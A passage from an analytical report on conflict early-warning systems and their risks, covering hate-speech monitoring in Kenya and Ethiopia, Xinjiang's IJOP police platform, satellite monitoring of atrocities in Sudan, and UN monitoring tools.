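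Hate-speech records can also reveal networks of users. The Sentinel Project's *Hatebase the Use of Network Analysis Tools to Follow Hate Through Twitter* (2013) linked each hateful term in tweets from April to June 2013 to the users who sent it and the users they mentioned or retweeted. The resulting map could distinguish one account that insulted a hundred people from a hundred unconnected people using the same slur, an important difference when judging a surge. But the map also put the targets of abuse in the same network as the abusers. The paper suggested using such maps to identify the people most often connected to hate speech in a region, and the users connected to them.

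Hatebase's makers said they had not designed it to single out users, according to Milenio Stadium's *Who determines what's hate?*. But Quinn (2019), who ran the project's technology, promoted it to police in *Monitoring hate speech as a law enforcement tool*, an article in a Canadian police magazine. Quinn wrote that Hatebase could help police decide where to send patrols, educators and community liaison staff, but also warned that misinterpreted data could do as much harm as good. In Britain, a national police hub for online hate crime uses HateLab's monitoring platform, according to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Using AI to tackle online hate crime*.

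Police use of these tools is therefore documented, but there is no documented case of anyone using Umati's or Hatebase's records to persecute people.

### Hate-speech law and government critics

A government can also use hate-speech law against its critics without a monitoring system. Ethiopia's parliament passed a law against hate speech and disinformation in February 2020, after a period of deadly ethnic violence. The law sets a heavier penalty for disinformation from social media accounts with more than 5,000 followers, a threshold that is a crude version of Umati's influence score.

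The following month, police arrested the journalist Yayesew Shimelis, who had posted that the government had ordered 200,000 graves to be prepared for Covid-19 deaths. The health ministry called the claim false, and prosecutors later charged Yayesew under the new law. Human Rights Watch criticised the case in 2020 as a threat to free speech. The charge was for false information, not hatred, but the case shows how the government could prosecute a critic under a law it had presented as a way to prevent violence. There is no evidence that automated detection played any part, and officials did not need software to find a public post by a known journalist.

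Ethiopia has also suffered from too little detection. Sabadin and colleagues cite Amnesty International's finding that Meta's systems failed to respond properly to posts targeting Tigrayans during the war in the north. Better classifiers might have protected people there, but might also have made it easier for the government to search for critics less prominent than Yayesew.

Kenya's 2008 law carries a similar risk. It covers insulting words that are "likely" to stir up ethnic hatred, even if the speaker does not intend this. In a survey by the Umati team, members of the public counted personal insults and negative comments about politicians as hate speech. If officials acted on every public complaint, they would often be acting against ordinary criticism. According to *Dangerous Talk in Kenya*, the country's cohesion commission has milder options than prosecution, including official warnings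 and public reconciliation. But Benesch reports that some supporters of Raila Odinga, who lost the 2013 election, felt that the peace campaign had suppressed dissent.

### What each safeguard costs

The simplest safeguard is to publish only totals. Umati shared summaries with the public and planned to open its data only to researchers and practitioners who accepted an honour code. But a mediator cannot use totals to decide which town to visit, and outsiders cannot check whether the totals are right. The team found the misfiled eviction threats only because it could reread the original statements.

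Stricter privacy rules made Hatebase's location data coarser, which left city governments, police and regional charities with too few local sightings of hate speech, according to Hatebase's *Plug-n-Play Hate Speech Monitoring* (2019). Some had to do their own monitoring. Hatebase responded with a web form for residents to report hate speech in their area, which brought back the detail that the privacy rules had removed.

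Deleting names protects people, though not completely. Muhammad and colleagues replaced the usernames mentioned in the tweets they studied with a placeholder, but anyone with an exact quotation may still be able to search for its author. Deletion also prevents analysts from judging a speaker's influence or noticing that one person wrote a hundred posts. A project could keep most of that information by giving each account a random code and a rough influence rating, then deleting the username and rewording any quotations it publishes. But it could no longer help particular people. The Umati project forwarded calls for help to an election-reporting service that could alert the police, although iHub's *Umati* describes the project as "not a legal or policing body".

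Local partners improve accuracy more than either of these measures, because they understand coded insults and know which speakers matter. Muhammad and colleagues say that native or near-native speakers should review the output of any model built on their data, and that nobody should use one to remove posts automatically. Human review is expensive and hard on the reviewers. Umati offered its monitors free counselling and still had to replace or retrain them after three to five months. Working with local partners also doesn't prevent surveillance. A later project, described in UNDP's *Online Election Monitoring in Kenya* (2022), worked with Kenyan organisations and also set out to identify the networks behind hate speech.

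For early warning, the best compromise is probably to let local reviewers read the original posts and to delete usernames before sharing anything outside the team. A mediator mostly needs to know which groups are in danger, where, and what rumour is spreading, while the speaker's name matters much more to someone who wants to make an arrest.

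## Xinjiang: a police platform that flags people as threats

David Mares said that EMBERS could have found an ordinary person in La Paz if the law had allowed it. In Xinjiang, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) tracks ordinary people by design. It collects data on everyone in the region and flags those it classes as possible threats for officials to investigate. Police have sent many flagged people to "political education" camps.

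CETC, a state-owned military contractor, built the platform for policing rather than adapting it from a humanitarian forecasting model. In March 2016 the company announced a contract for a program that would collate data on citizens' everyday behaviour and flag unusual activity to predict terrorism. The platform is relevant here because it issues warnings about named people to a state that also defines what counts as a threat and commands the police.

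### What the platform collects

Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in May 2019. The group obtained a copy of the mobile app that officials use to communicate with the platform, and enlisted Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers. They could see what the app required officials to record and investigate, but not how the central system selected people to flag.

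Some of the data come from cameras and checkpoints that record where people go. Some of the cameras have facial recognition. Other data come from "wifi sniffers", which collect the unique addresses of phones and computers. Gates at some checkpoints also collect identifiers from the phones of people who think they are only showing an ID card. Drivers have to swipe their ID cards to buy petrol. The platform also appears to use electricity readings and records of parcel deliveries.

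Officials collect the rest of the data. Since 2014, Xinjiang has sent 200,000 employees of government agencies and state companies to visit people regularly at home. The app prompts officials to record a person's height to the centimetre, blood type, bank account, relatives, car and religious status, and links this information to the person's national ID number.

### Who counts as suspicious

The app lists 36 "person types" for special attention and 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp, Viber and several virtual private networks, although using these tools was not a crime in China. Donating to a mosque could attract suspicion, and so could "not socializing with neighbors, often avoiding using the front door". Most of the warning signs do not mention religion or ethnicity.

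| What sets off an investigation | What the official has to find out |
|---|---|
| Unusual electricity use | Whether the person has new appliances, is renovating, farms, or owns tools with no domestic use |
| A driver buys petrol for a car registered to someone else | Why the names differ |
| A phone, ID card or vehicle goes "off-grid" | Where it went and whether the explanation is suspicious |
| A person stays abroad "for too long" | Which country, why, and whom they know there |
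| A relative gets a new phone number | Why the relative wanted it |

When an ID card goes off-grid, one explanation an official can choose is that its owner is undergoing "political education", so the platform could apparently lose track of people the state was holding.

The app also directed officials to investigate the relatives of migrants, of people who had left the country and of people who could not be reached by phone. A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin said an official phoned her mother and asked how long she had had her phone number. Her mother said 11 years, the official insisted it was seven, and she hung up in fright. She then got a new SIM card with her son's ID and used it to call Aylin, and the authorities detained both mother and son. The platform treated a new number and a phone registered to someone else as warning signs, but it is unclear whether it flagged her.

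### From flag to detention

A flag reaches an official's phone as an "investigative mission". The official questions the person or their relatives, often checks their phone, fills in a form and decides whether the police should investigate further. When a checkpoint recognises someone on a list, the app can give one of three instructions: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. The app also scores officials on how well they complete their tasks. Falling short is risky, because the authorities also detain officials they consider disloyal as part of the same campaign.

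Leaked files show how many of the people flagged by the platform were sent to camps. In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the China Cables, which include four secret June 2017 bulletins about the platform. Bulletin 14 reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in about a week. The Irish Times' *China Cables* gives the fullest breakdown.

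| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 3% |
| Not in any of these groups | 419 | 2% |

The authorities detained two-thirds of the people flagged that week. According to ICIJ, officials could not find some of the rest, and some had died but other people were using their ID cards. The bulletin also described some students and government officials as "difficult to handle".

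The two-thirds figure measures how readily officials acted on a flag, not the platform's precision. Measuring precision would require knowing how many of the 24,412 people would otherwise have committed violence, which the detentions made impossible to observe. The officials acted on most flags within days, whereas diplomats often do nothing about a warning of mass killing.

People could also be detained just because officials could not rule out that they would commit violence, even if it did not seem likely. Bulletin 20 dealt with Zapya, a file-sharing app popular among Muslims for exchanging religious texts, which 1,869,100 Uyghurs in Xinjiang had used. ICIJ's *How China Targets Uighurs 'One by One' for Using a Mobile App* quotes the bulletin's order to investigate users individually and put anyone who could not be cleared of suspicion into "concentrated training".

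According to the bulletin, 32 of these users had joined terrorist organisations. The example detector from the introduction catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If those 32 were the only real cases, it would flag about 650 innocent users for every member it caught.

### The Aksu List

A second leak gives the reasons for detaining particular people. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses a spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture titled "List of IJOP Trainees", listing more than 2,000 detainees by name. The spreadsheet dates from late 2018 and came from an anonymous source through Radio Free Asia. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 people on the list as close relatives, and 14 of the 27 Chinese mobile numbers on it led to accounts on the messaging app WeChat, most of which appeared to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu.

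The list shows that the platform flagged a "Ms. T" for "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and the list gives their length to the second. When researchers rang the number, her sister answered. Other people were on the list for travelling to another city in Xinjiang, repeatedly switching off their phones, being young and "untrustworthy", or studying the Quran, which one man had done in the mid-1980s.

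About 10% of the entries mention terrorism or extremism, but none of these includes an allegation that the detainee committed, plotted or supported violence. Roughly one in five of these detainees had downloaded or shared forbidden material. The rest were related to someone who had done so, or to someone detained for terrorism or extremism. Human Rights Watch concludes that the platform flagged the vast majority of people on the list for lawful, non-violent behaviour. The list covers only detainees from one area, so it cannot show how many people officials investigated and cleared.

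An official who helped run the system told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that police had first arrested people who spread terrorism videos, funded a militant group or took part in riots. After arrest quotas were introduced, officials tried to meet them by detaining people who argued with neighbours, drank or seemed lazy, and accusing them of extremism. If that account is typical, the warnings were partly an excuse for arrests that the quotas already required.

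Later the same officials rarely marked anyone as suspicious, because they had more checks than they could carry out. They would visit a villager whom the system had lost track of and ask, in effect, whether he had just been working in his fields. If he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine. Human review is a common safeguard for automated warnings, but these reviewers first detained people to fill a quota and later cleared people without checking, largely regardless of the danger anyone posed.

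### Fixed rules and machine learning

James Mulvenon, a specialist in Chinese government documents who reviewed the China Cables, told ICIJ that the platform was a machine-learning system that substituted artificial intelligence for human judgement. But Human Rights Watch found from the platform's app that much of the system seemed to work through simpler, fixed rules of the form "if a, then b". Under one such rule, police investigate a driver who is not the car's registered owner.

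The central system may also have used statistical models, but to what extent is unknown. Human Rights Watch calls it "largely a black box", and ICIJ refers to an "as-yet-unknown algorithm". Facial recognition relies on machine learning, so police in 2017 most likely used machine learning to help identify people and fixed rules to select many of those to investigate.

If so, a state does not need advanced forecasting to build such a platform. It needs records linked by ID number, many officials to make visits, and police whom no court restrains. Denying China models like VIEWS or EMBERS would have made no difference. Whether such a platform counts as AI may also matter legally, because the European Union's ban on some individual crime prediction, covered later, applies to AI systems.

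Fixed rules also make it easier to say who is responsible. Somebody in Xinjiang decided that high electricity use should prompt a visit, whereas the designer of a neural network may not know why it flagged someone. Such a rule also produces no probability, so a household that uses too much electricity gets the same visit whether the chance that its members are making bombs is one in ten or one in ten million.

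Replacing the rules with machine learning would not necessarily have made the flags more accurate. A model needs past cases with known outcomes to learn from, and Xinjiang had few attacks but a huge number of detentions. A model trained on the detentions would predict whom the police detain. In 2017 CETC and the police set up a laboratory in Urumqi, the regional capital, whose first grants included research on patterns in data from phones and checkpoints. Human Rights Watch believes the aim was to predict the population's everyday life and resistance. The current platform may therefore rely on machine learning much more than one would infer from the 2017 app.

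### China's answer

China presents its measures in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism, and there had been serious violence in the region. ICIJ reports that rioting Uyghurs killed nearly 200 people in Urumqi in 2009, most of them Han Chinese, and that Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities from 2013. In March 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014.

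The Chinese government dismissed the China Cables as "pure fabrication and fake news". Its embassy in London said there were no detention camps, only vocational centres for preventing terrorism, whose trainees could go home regularly. The embassy added that Xinjiang had thousands of terrorist incidents between the 1990s and 2016, and none in the three years since these measures began.

The claim of forgery is hard to believe. ICIJ's *Read the China Cables Documents* reports that the files came through a chain of exiled Uyghurs, and that two people who knew the signature of Zhu Hailun, then Xinjiang's top security official, recognised it on the documents. Mulvenon, who also judged them authentic, worked for a contractor to US intelligence agencies, so he was not neutral. But the app, the bulletins and the Aksu List reached researchers separately, and all three show the same platform flagging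 people for similar reasons. The leaked camp manual also contradicts the embassy, because it tells staff to double-lock dormitory doors and prevent escapes.

Three years without an attack would be a real benefit, but outsiders cannot easily check the claim because the state tightly controls information about violence in Xinjiang. Even if true, it would be weak evidence that the platform flags the right people, because a government that locks up a large enough part of a population will probably catch most future attackers. By 2019 the camps held up to a million people, according to estimates that Human Rights Watch considers credible. Human Rights Watch also found that the app told officials to look out for the families of suicide bombers, but that many, if not most, of the warning signs had no clear link to terrorism.

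### Where the data went next

The authorities repurposed ordinary civilian records to build the platform, treating petrol purchases, electricity readings and parcel deliveries as evidence about loyalty. Officials have in turn used the police data for civilian purposes, screening applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes and picking out model Communist Party members, according to Human Rights Watch.

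In Turpan, officials used the police platform to select politically reliable people for a scheme that sends groups of Uyghurs to work in factories elsewhere in China, often under coercion. The scheme also drew on data from compulsory medical examinations. Of the Xinjiang examples, this comes closest to the fear that data collected for people's welfare will be used to control them.

### Warning systems proposed with ChatGPT

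OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has since found users in or linked to China asking for help with similar plans. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes accounts that wrote sales pitches for a tool to search foreign social media for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. The users claimed that its findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify this. The tool's code mostly referred to a small version of Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download, so banning the accounts may not have stopped the tool.

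OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) reports two more proposals. A user probably connected to a Chinese government entity wanted help writing a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning when people classed as "Uyghur-related and high-risk" were travelling. The proposal did not define that category. Another user wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client, that would scan X, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content.

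The inflow model is described in the terms of early warning, but it would predict journeys. Someone who has booked a ticket will usually travel, so the model's warnings could have very high precision and still contain no information about violence, because the danger is already assumed in the label "high-risk".

OpenAI could not confirm whether any part of the Chinese government had used either tool, or what technology the user behind the Uyghur proposal had in mind. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring. Eight months later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) stated that "Chinese government entities" had asked for help with the Uyghur proposal. This is firmer than OpenAI's original wording, but the report gives no new evidence for the change.

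The June 2026 report also describes accounts that mainly produced propaganda about American tariffs and technology. *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), OpenAI's separate report on the case, says that these users also sought "public opinion risk assessments" about protests, petitions, crowd movements in Shanghai and incidents involving the police. The phrase could mean forecasting unrest or only judging how badly an incident would look online.

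The same users asked ChatGPT to outline a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send risk notifications. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but did not suggest how to collect it. OpenAI inferred a link to China's public security system from the users' terminology but could not establish which institution they worked for.

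These cases are weak evidence that China has built any of the proposed systems, but better evidence of demand, since several apparently unrelated users wanted to detect travellers, critics or protests early. OpenAI calls its findings a limited snapshot of individual users, and they would not include police who run Chinese models on their own computers. The company also has an interest in the contrast it draws between "democratic AI" and China's version.

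### Similar systems elsewhere in China

Procurement records are stronger evidence of what the state has bought. Human Rights Watch found a January 2020 document for a platform of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, which has China's highest concentration of Hui Muslims. CETC built it for nearly $43 million. It is unclear how the authorities use it.

*Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the American research group C4ADS, traces the suppliers of digital surveillance in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Kondi concludes that all four regions use the same surveillance architecture, and that its procurement networks are designed to stay ahead of sanctions and export controls. According to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026), the study draws on more than 300,000 government and company records. Those records include the official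 phrase "Eliminate Unseen Threats".

A purchase does not prove that a system works. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) examined about 76,000 procurement notices from across China and found that coordination between surveillance systems was "partial at best" and that their effectiveness was uncertain. The technology has improved greatly since then, and new projects keep appearing. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) notes that Hong Kong announced plans in September 2026 for an AI-powered "City Brain". In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, aligned with the Chinese government, that misused its Claude models.

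*The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Mei, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, says that the Chinese Communist Party increasingly relies on AI for internal security and may be creating new vulnerabilities. The official in Xinjiang had already described one possible weakness. When exhausted staff record that every missing villager was in the fields, the central system fills up with reassuring reports that nobody has checked. Better software would process these reports faster but wouldn't make them more accurate.

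## Sudan: public satellite warnings and the armed groups that read them

Two projects monitoring Sudan have published their warnings for anyone to read, including the armed groups doing the killing, whereas Xinjiang's police platform sends its warnings only to officials. Nathaniel Raymond, an American human rights investigator, ran the daily work of the first, the Satellite Sentinel Project, and now directs the second, the Humanitarian Research Lab at the Yale School of Public Health. Both projects use satellite images to look for threats to civilians, and a single warning may concern one road, base or camp.

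### The Satellite Sentinel Project

The project started in December 2010, about two weeks before southern Sudan voted on independence. The actor George Clooney co-founded it, and the charity Not On Our Watch paid for it. The satellite company DigitalGlobe supplied images, a team at the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative analysed them, and the campaign group Enough Project publicised the results. According to the podcast episode *Grave Oversight*, the project was meant to warn civilians, document destruction, and find out whether armies that knew they were being watched would restrain themselves.

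According to the Satellite Sentinel Project's *Siege* (2012), the project issued a "human security alert" when a build-up of forces or improved infrastructure showed that an armed group intended, or was able, to attack civilians, displace them or restrict their movement. Roads were important evidence because the army needed them to move tanks. In a 2023 interview with The Record, *Tracking atrocities in Sudan*, Raymond recalled watching the army build roads and burn villages near Abyei, a disputed border area, two to three weeks before it attacked in May 2011. The project issued an alert, and the army attacked from the two directions the team expected.

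The Harvard team worked entirely by hand. They plotted the range of bombers with string on a laminated map, and guessed attack routes from herders' seasonal paths, which they found in old anthropology books. They once mistook a herd of longhorn cattle for infantry advancing on a village, until an outside analyst corrected them. Raymond, Davies and colleagues (2013), all former staff, explain in their assessment *While We Watched* that when the team saw what looked like a tank, they measured it and reported it as "consistent with" a particular type, never simply as "a tank".

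There is no good evidence that the project deterred anyone. The army took Abyei despite the alert, and the former staff conclude that the project did not demonstrably change the calculations of armed groups or foreign governments. They suggest this was because Clooney and the Enough Project were campaigning against Sudan's government, which made the reports look biased, and because foreign policymakers had their own intelligence.

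### The capture of Chinese road workers in January 2012

On 25 January 2012 the project issued an alert for the Nuba Mountains in South Kordofan, where the army was fighting rebels of the Sudan People's Liberation Movement-North. *Brewing Siege?* (Zapata, 2012) summarises the alert's evidence that the army was fortifying roads, lengthening airstrips and cutting off exits around the Kauda Valley. A news article on ReliefWeb, a UN information service, also mentions images of road construction. It reports that Sudan's army accused the project of helping the rebels.

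On 28 January the rebels destroyed an army convoy between the towns of Rashad and Al-Abbasiya and took 29 Chinese workers from a road-building project, according to AFP's *Release 'soon' for 29 Chinese* (2012). The rebels said they had taken the workers for their own safety after a battle (Buckley, *China says 29 workers remain captive in Sudan*, 2012). Sudan's state news agency announced that the army had freed 14 of them, but Chinese officials did not confirm this.

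The former staff's published assessments do not show that the images led to the capture. *While We Watched* does not mention the workers. Neither does *Building data responsibility into humanitarian action*, a UN paper in which Raymond, Al Achkar and colleagues (2016) describe the project's risks. They write that the team constantly had to manage the danger of giving armed groups an advantage, and eventually could not tell when it was reducing threats and when it was making them worse. *Why Crisis Mapping Requires a Moral Compass* (Heaton, 2012), published about two weeks after the capture, summarises an article in which project staff asked, as a general question, whether crisis mappers sometimes give "bad actors" useful intelligence.

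The circumstantial evidence for a link is weak. The timing is suggestive, but the project issued 28 reports in 18 months, or about one every 20 days, so a randomly chosen day had up to a 15% chance of falling in the three days after a report. The published summaries describe positions around the Kauda Valley and near the southern border, while AFP's *Sudan army frees 14 kidnapped Chinese* puts the capture in the north-east of the state. *Evidence of Sudan Armed Forces Deployment in South Kordofan* (Raymond and Clements, 2011) had already included images of roadworks a year earlier. Local fighters could also easily have known about a road crew with more than 20 foreign workers without the reports.

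A picture of the workers' road published before the attack would strengthen the case that rebels used a public warning to capture them, and a rebel's account of using the picture would strengthen it further. Without either, this misuse is feared but undocumented.

Harvard left the project in June 2012. Raymond and his co-authors write in the UN paper that it left because the team saw no responsible way to reduce the risks. Harvard then set up a programme to write technical and ethical standards for this kind of work, according to the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Making the World a Witness* (2012).

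### How the Yale lab works

The lab began monitoring Sudan's current war in May 2023, a month after fighting broke out between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. Its staff decide where to look using news, social media, reports from people on the ground and heat sensors on NASA satellites that can detect fires. They then obtain commercial satellite images, sometimes several a day of the same place, and compare them over time to look for burned roofs, roadblocks, new vehicles or signs of displaced people. Satellite companies can limit which images the lab gets.

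Analysts check satellite images against other sources and decide how confident they are in what they see. After the RSF took El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, analysts compared images of a cemetery in the city. Radio Dabanga's *Yale lab ‘confirms RSF mass killings and cover-up in El Fasher’* reports that they found about 90 burial mounds from the weeks before the takeover and no new ones in the month after it. A program could count the mounds, but a fall to zero might mean that people had stopped dying. The analysts had also found objects consistent with piles of bodies, so they could interpret the lack of new mounds as a sign that ordinary burials had stopped.

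The lab uses software for part of the searching and sorting. Raymond told The Record that it needs AI and programs that collect online text to get through the volume of data. An earlier tool, adapted from a NASA algorithm for finding craters on the Moon and Mars, detected hut roofs and made it quicker to count burned huts. But he warned that new methods create new blind spots and that badly chosen settings can degrade the results.

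The lab's warnings depend on the judgement of a small team, who make the forecasts themselves. In his accounts, Raymond describes analysts reasoning from burned villages, roads, weather and the strength of each side. He does not describe a model that, like VIEWS, produces a probability. Machine learning helps the lab notice things sooner.

### What the lab predicted about El Fasher

The lab had documented the RSF's killing of Masalit civilians in West Darfur. By July 2023 its analysts could see that the pattern of arson pointed towards El Fasher, where many people had taken refuge. They thought that an RSF attack on as many as 1.5 million people was likely, that the army would not hold the city, and that its capture would lead to mass killing of the Fur and Zaghawa. They did not expect the RSF to arrive before the dry season, because rain had made the roads impassable.

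In *Written Testimony* to a British parliamentary committee, Raymond (2026) says he gave this assessment privately to members of the UN Security Council that month. He urged them to move peacekeepers from South Sudan within four months. By November 2023 the lab considered an assault imminent. In January 2024 it turned down further money from the US State Department so that it could issue warnings independently.

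The lab published its first independent public report on 16 April 2024, identifying arson attacks on nine villages west of El Fasher and declaring that the siege had begun. It had published nearly 70 reports by the time the RSF finished surrounding the city with an earthen wall. According to ADF Magazine, the lab showed that the wall was meant to trap people inside. The RSF took the city on 26 October 2025.

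The lab was right about the place, the attacker and the likely victims more than two years ahead. It was less accurate about timing, which is also a weakness of VIEWS. The siege began about five months after the lab called an assault imminent, and the city fell 18 months after that.

Outsiders can check the public reports, but the evidence for the earlier briefings is Raymond's testimony, which he based on the lab's messages, notes and phone records. No one has published a tally of the lab's warnings and their outcomes. El Fasher is one clear success, but it does not show how often the lab warns of attacks that never happen.

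Raymond says British officials heard the warnings more than two dozen times. In the House of Commons International Development Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he says he warned the foreign secretary's senior staff of an imminent threat to Zamzam, a large camp near the city, before the RSF captured the camp in April 2025. He told the committee that Britain failed to act because it put its relationship with the United Arab Emirates first. He accuses the Emirates of supplying the RSF with drones and artillery, which the Emirates deny. According to Westminster Brief's *Darfur*, a minister told the House of Lords the day after he testified that the evidence was "compelling and impressive", though she did not agree with all of it. She had asked officials for new advice on Britain's duty to prevent genocide.

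### How many people died

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded about 76,500 deaths worldwide in 2025 from one-sided violence, meaning deliberate attacks on civilians. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), that was more than five times the 2024 figure and the highest since 1994, mainly because of the killings in El Fasher. VIEWS does not forecast deaths from one-sided violence.

Uppsala's best estimate for El Fasher is 60,000 deaths, with a high estimate of 75,000 and a much lower minimum. Paola Vesco and colleagues explain in allAfrica's *Sudan's Death Toll in 2025 Could Be As High As 100,000* (2026) that the best estimate draws directly on the Yale lab's estimate, so it is not an independent check on the lab. Other reporting does support the conclusion that there was large-scale killing. More than three-quarters of the one-sided deaths Uppsala recorded worldwide in 2025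 come from this estimate.

The lab based its figure of 60,000 deaths on reports from people on the ground, UN figures, Sudanese journalism and satellite images. JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan’s El-Fasher* (2025) reports that analysts found at least 150 clusters of objects consistent with human remains. If those clusters accounted for all the deaths, each would contain an average of 400 bodies, so the total must depend heavily on the other sources. The RSF burned and buried bodies for months, which will probably make a full count impossible.

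ACLED counted only about 19,000 deaths from political violence in all of Sudan that year. It uses the most conservative figure when sources disagree and leaves out deaths it cannot link to a specific incident. The UN's human rights office concluded that at least 6,000 people died in the first days of the massacre alone. A year later, Human Rights Watch's *Sudan* (2026) quoted a resident who had returned to find the city destroyed and largely abandoned.

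### What a fighter can learn from a satellite image

Public warnings can contain detailed military information. The Satellite Sentinel Project's *Chokepoint* (27 January 2012) described an army base at Toroge, on the main route that civilians reportedly used to flee to the Yida refugee camp. It estimated that the base held at least a battalion, with 80 to 90 tents, artillery and what appeared to be battle tanks. One of the images was two days old. A source on the ground later told the Enough Project that smoke visible in the images came from a battle for control of that road.

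| Detail | Example | What a hostile reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Troop position | The army base at Toroge | The size of the force and its weapons |
| Escape route | The road past Toroge to Yida | Where to intercept people who are fleeing |
| Gathering place | A camp outside the UN compound in Kadugli, June 2011 | Where displaced people are sheltering |
| Damage | Fuel stations in El Obeid, 2026 | Which targets to strike again |

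The danger of a public satellite warning depends on what its readers already know. The rebels might not have known how many tanks the army had at Toroge, so that information could have helped them. The RSF knew which villages it had burned and where it had built the wall around El Fasher, so it learned little from pictures of them except that somebody was watching. A picture of where the villagers had gone would have been far more useful to it.

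Large camps are hard to hide, and everyone fighting around El Fasher knew where Zamzam was. The locations of new and informal shelters are more sensitive, because people may have chosen them to avoid being found. The image of the Kadugli camp was harmless when the UN paper reprinted it in 2016, but publishing it in the summer of 2011, amid reports of systematic killings in the town, could have directed attackers to the people sheltering there. Humanitarian agencies face a similar problem, covered in the next section, when they give hospital coordinates to warring parties.

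There is no documented case of an attack on civilians that followed from either group's images.

### Delaying, cropping and withholding

The Harvard team removed all coordinates from its images and edited out well-known landmarks. The former staff admit in the UN paper that this never removed the threat entirely. A fighter who grew up nearby may recognise a bend in the road. These edits probably protect people less now than in 2011, because software can match a picture to other satellite images of the same area.

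Delaying a warning works best for troops and vehicles that move, but does little for a camp that stays in one place for months or a valley with one way out. Delay also makes the warning less useful to residents. The Satellite Sentinel Project timed its reports for about 7 a.m. in East Africa so that people in danger might hear the findings on the morning news.

Raymond told The Record that the Yale lab has a "constant responsibility" to let perpetrators know they are being watched without giving them an intelligence advantage. This principle leaves each decision to the lab's judgement. The UN paper he co-wrote goes further and recommends setting "bright line" rules before a project starts on what never to collect or share, and deciding in advance what would make the team stop immediately.

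In November 2026, the lab reported that Sudan's army had bombarded vehicles and buildings in El Nahud, West Kordofan, including some in residential areas, and that many civilians were still in the city. Radio Dabanga's *Sudan war* (2026) says the lab usually publishes detailed images to support its findings, but this time withheld the damage images and exact locations to protect civilians. The army was approaching the city, and precise images could have helped it or its opponents choose where to strike next.

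The lab has not been as cautious everywhere. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) describes a report on a military build-up at an Ethiopian base in Asosa between 23 and 28 August 2026, which the lab linked to a possible RSF attack on the Sudanese city of Ed Damazin. The lab published the report on 28 August, the last day it covered. The two decisions are consistent if the lab's main concern is protecting civilians. Exact locations in El Nahud would have exposed residents. Details of the base could help Sudan's army, but they also gave people in Ed Damazin notice of a possible attack.

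### The cost of staying silent

El Fasher gives some idea of the harm that withholding warnings can do, which is harder to imagine than the risk of publishing them. From July 2023 to April 2024 the lab shared its warnings mainly in private, and governments could ignore them without having to explain themselves to the public. Residents also had their best chance of leaving during those months, before the siege. Many already knew what the RSF had done in West Darfur, so a public forecast might not have changed their decisions, but it would have given them and local aid groups another reason to prepare.

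The 18 months of public reports that followed did not save the city either. By the end, a wall surrounded El Fasher, and people inside could do little with a warning. Raymond had said in 2023 that he had no way to measure whether monitoring protects anyone, and the events in El Fasher do not provide one. They do show that accurate public warnings can fail when no government is willing to act.

Publishing the satellite images also made it harder for the RSF to deny the killings and gave members of parliament more basis for asking British ministers what they had known. Raymond told AFP that satellite images were the only way to monitor what was happening in the city (*In Sudan, satellite images uncover atrocities in El-Fasher*, 2025). The International Criminal Court and UN agencies also cited the earlier project's reports.

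The best compromise is probably to publish evidence of what attackers have done or are preparing to do, but withhold the locations of survivors, informal shelters and open escape routes. Governments considering a rescue can get those details privately. The public cannot check what is withheld, as at El Nahud, where readers had to take the lab's word for the damage. The lab could reduce that problem by showing withheld images to independent analysts at the time and publishing them once the people in them have moved to safety.

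## The United Nations and African regional bodies: sharing warnings with states

Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab can publish a warning about an army without asking that army's government. The United Nations usually needs a state's consent to work on its territory, and the African Union is made up of the states it may have to warn about. Both therefore share many warnings with governments in confidence. Restricting access this way keeps sensitive information from the public and some armed groups, but some of the governments that receive it endanger civilians themselves.

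### SAGE, Qatalog and Sparrow

Soldiers, police and civilian staff in UN peacekeeping missions log attacks, abductions, protests, troop movements and rising tensions in a database called SAGE (Situational Awareness Geospatial Enterprise). According to ZIF, a German institute for peace operations, any section of a mission that needs the data can see it. Researchers have suggested training a model on these records to map the probability of armed clashes or attacks on civilians in each district.

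Albrecht (2023), in *Predictive Technologies in Conflict Prevention*, a paper for the United Nations University, found that the UN had not done this. The UN also used two other tools. Qatalog, built by its innovation office, Global Pulse, analyses public radio talk shows and Twitter posts in 39 languages. Sparrow, built by its department for political affairs, separates posts by bots from those by real people so that UN officials can follow genuine political opinion on Twitter. The UN used all three tools to monitor current and past events, not to predict future ones.

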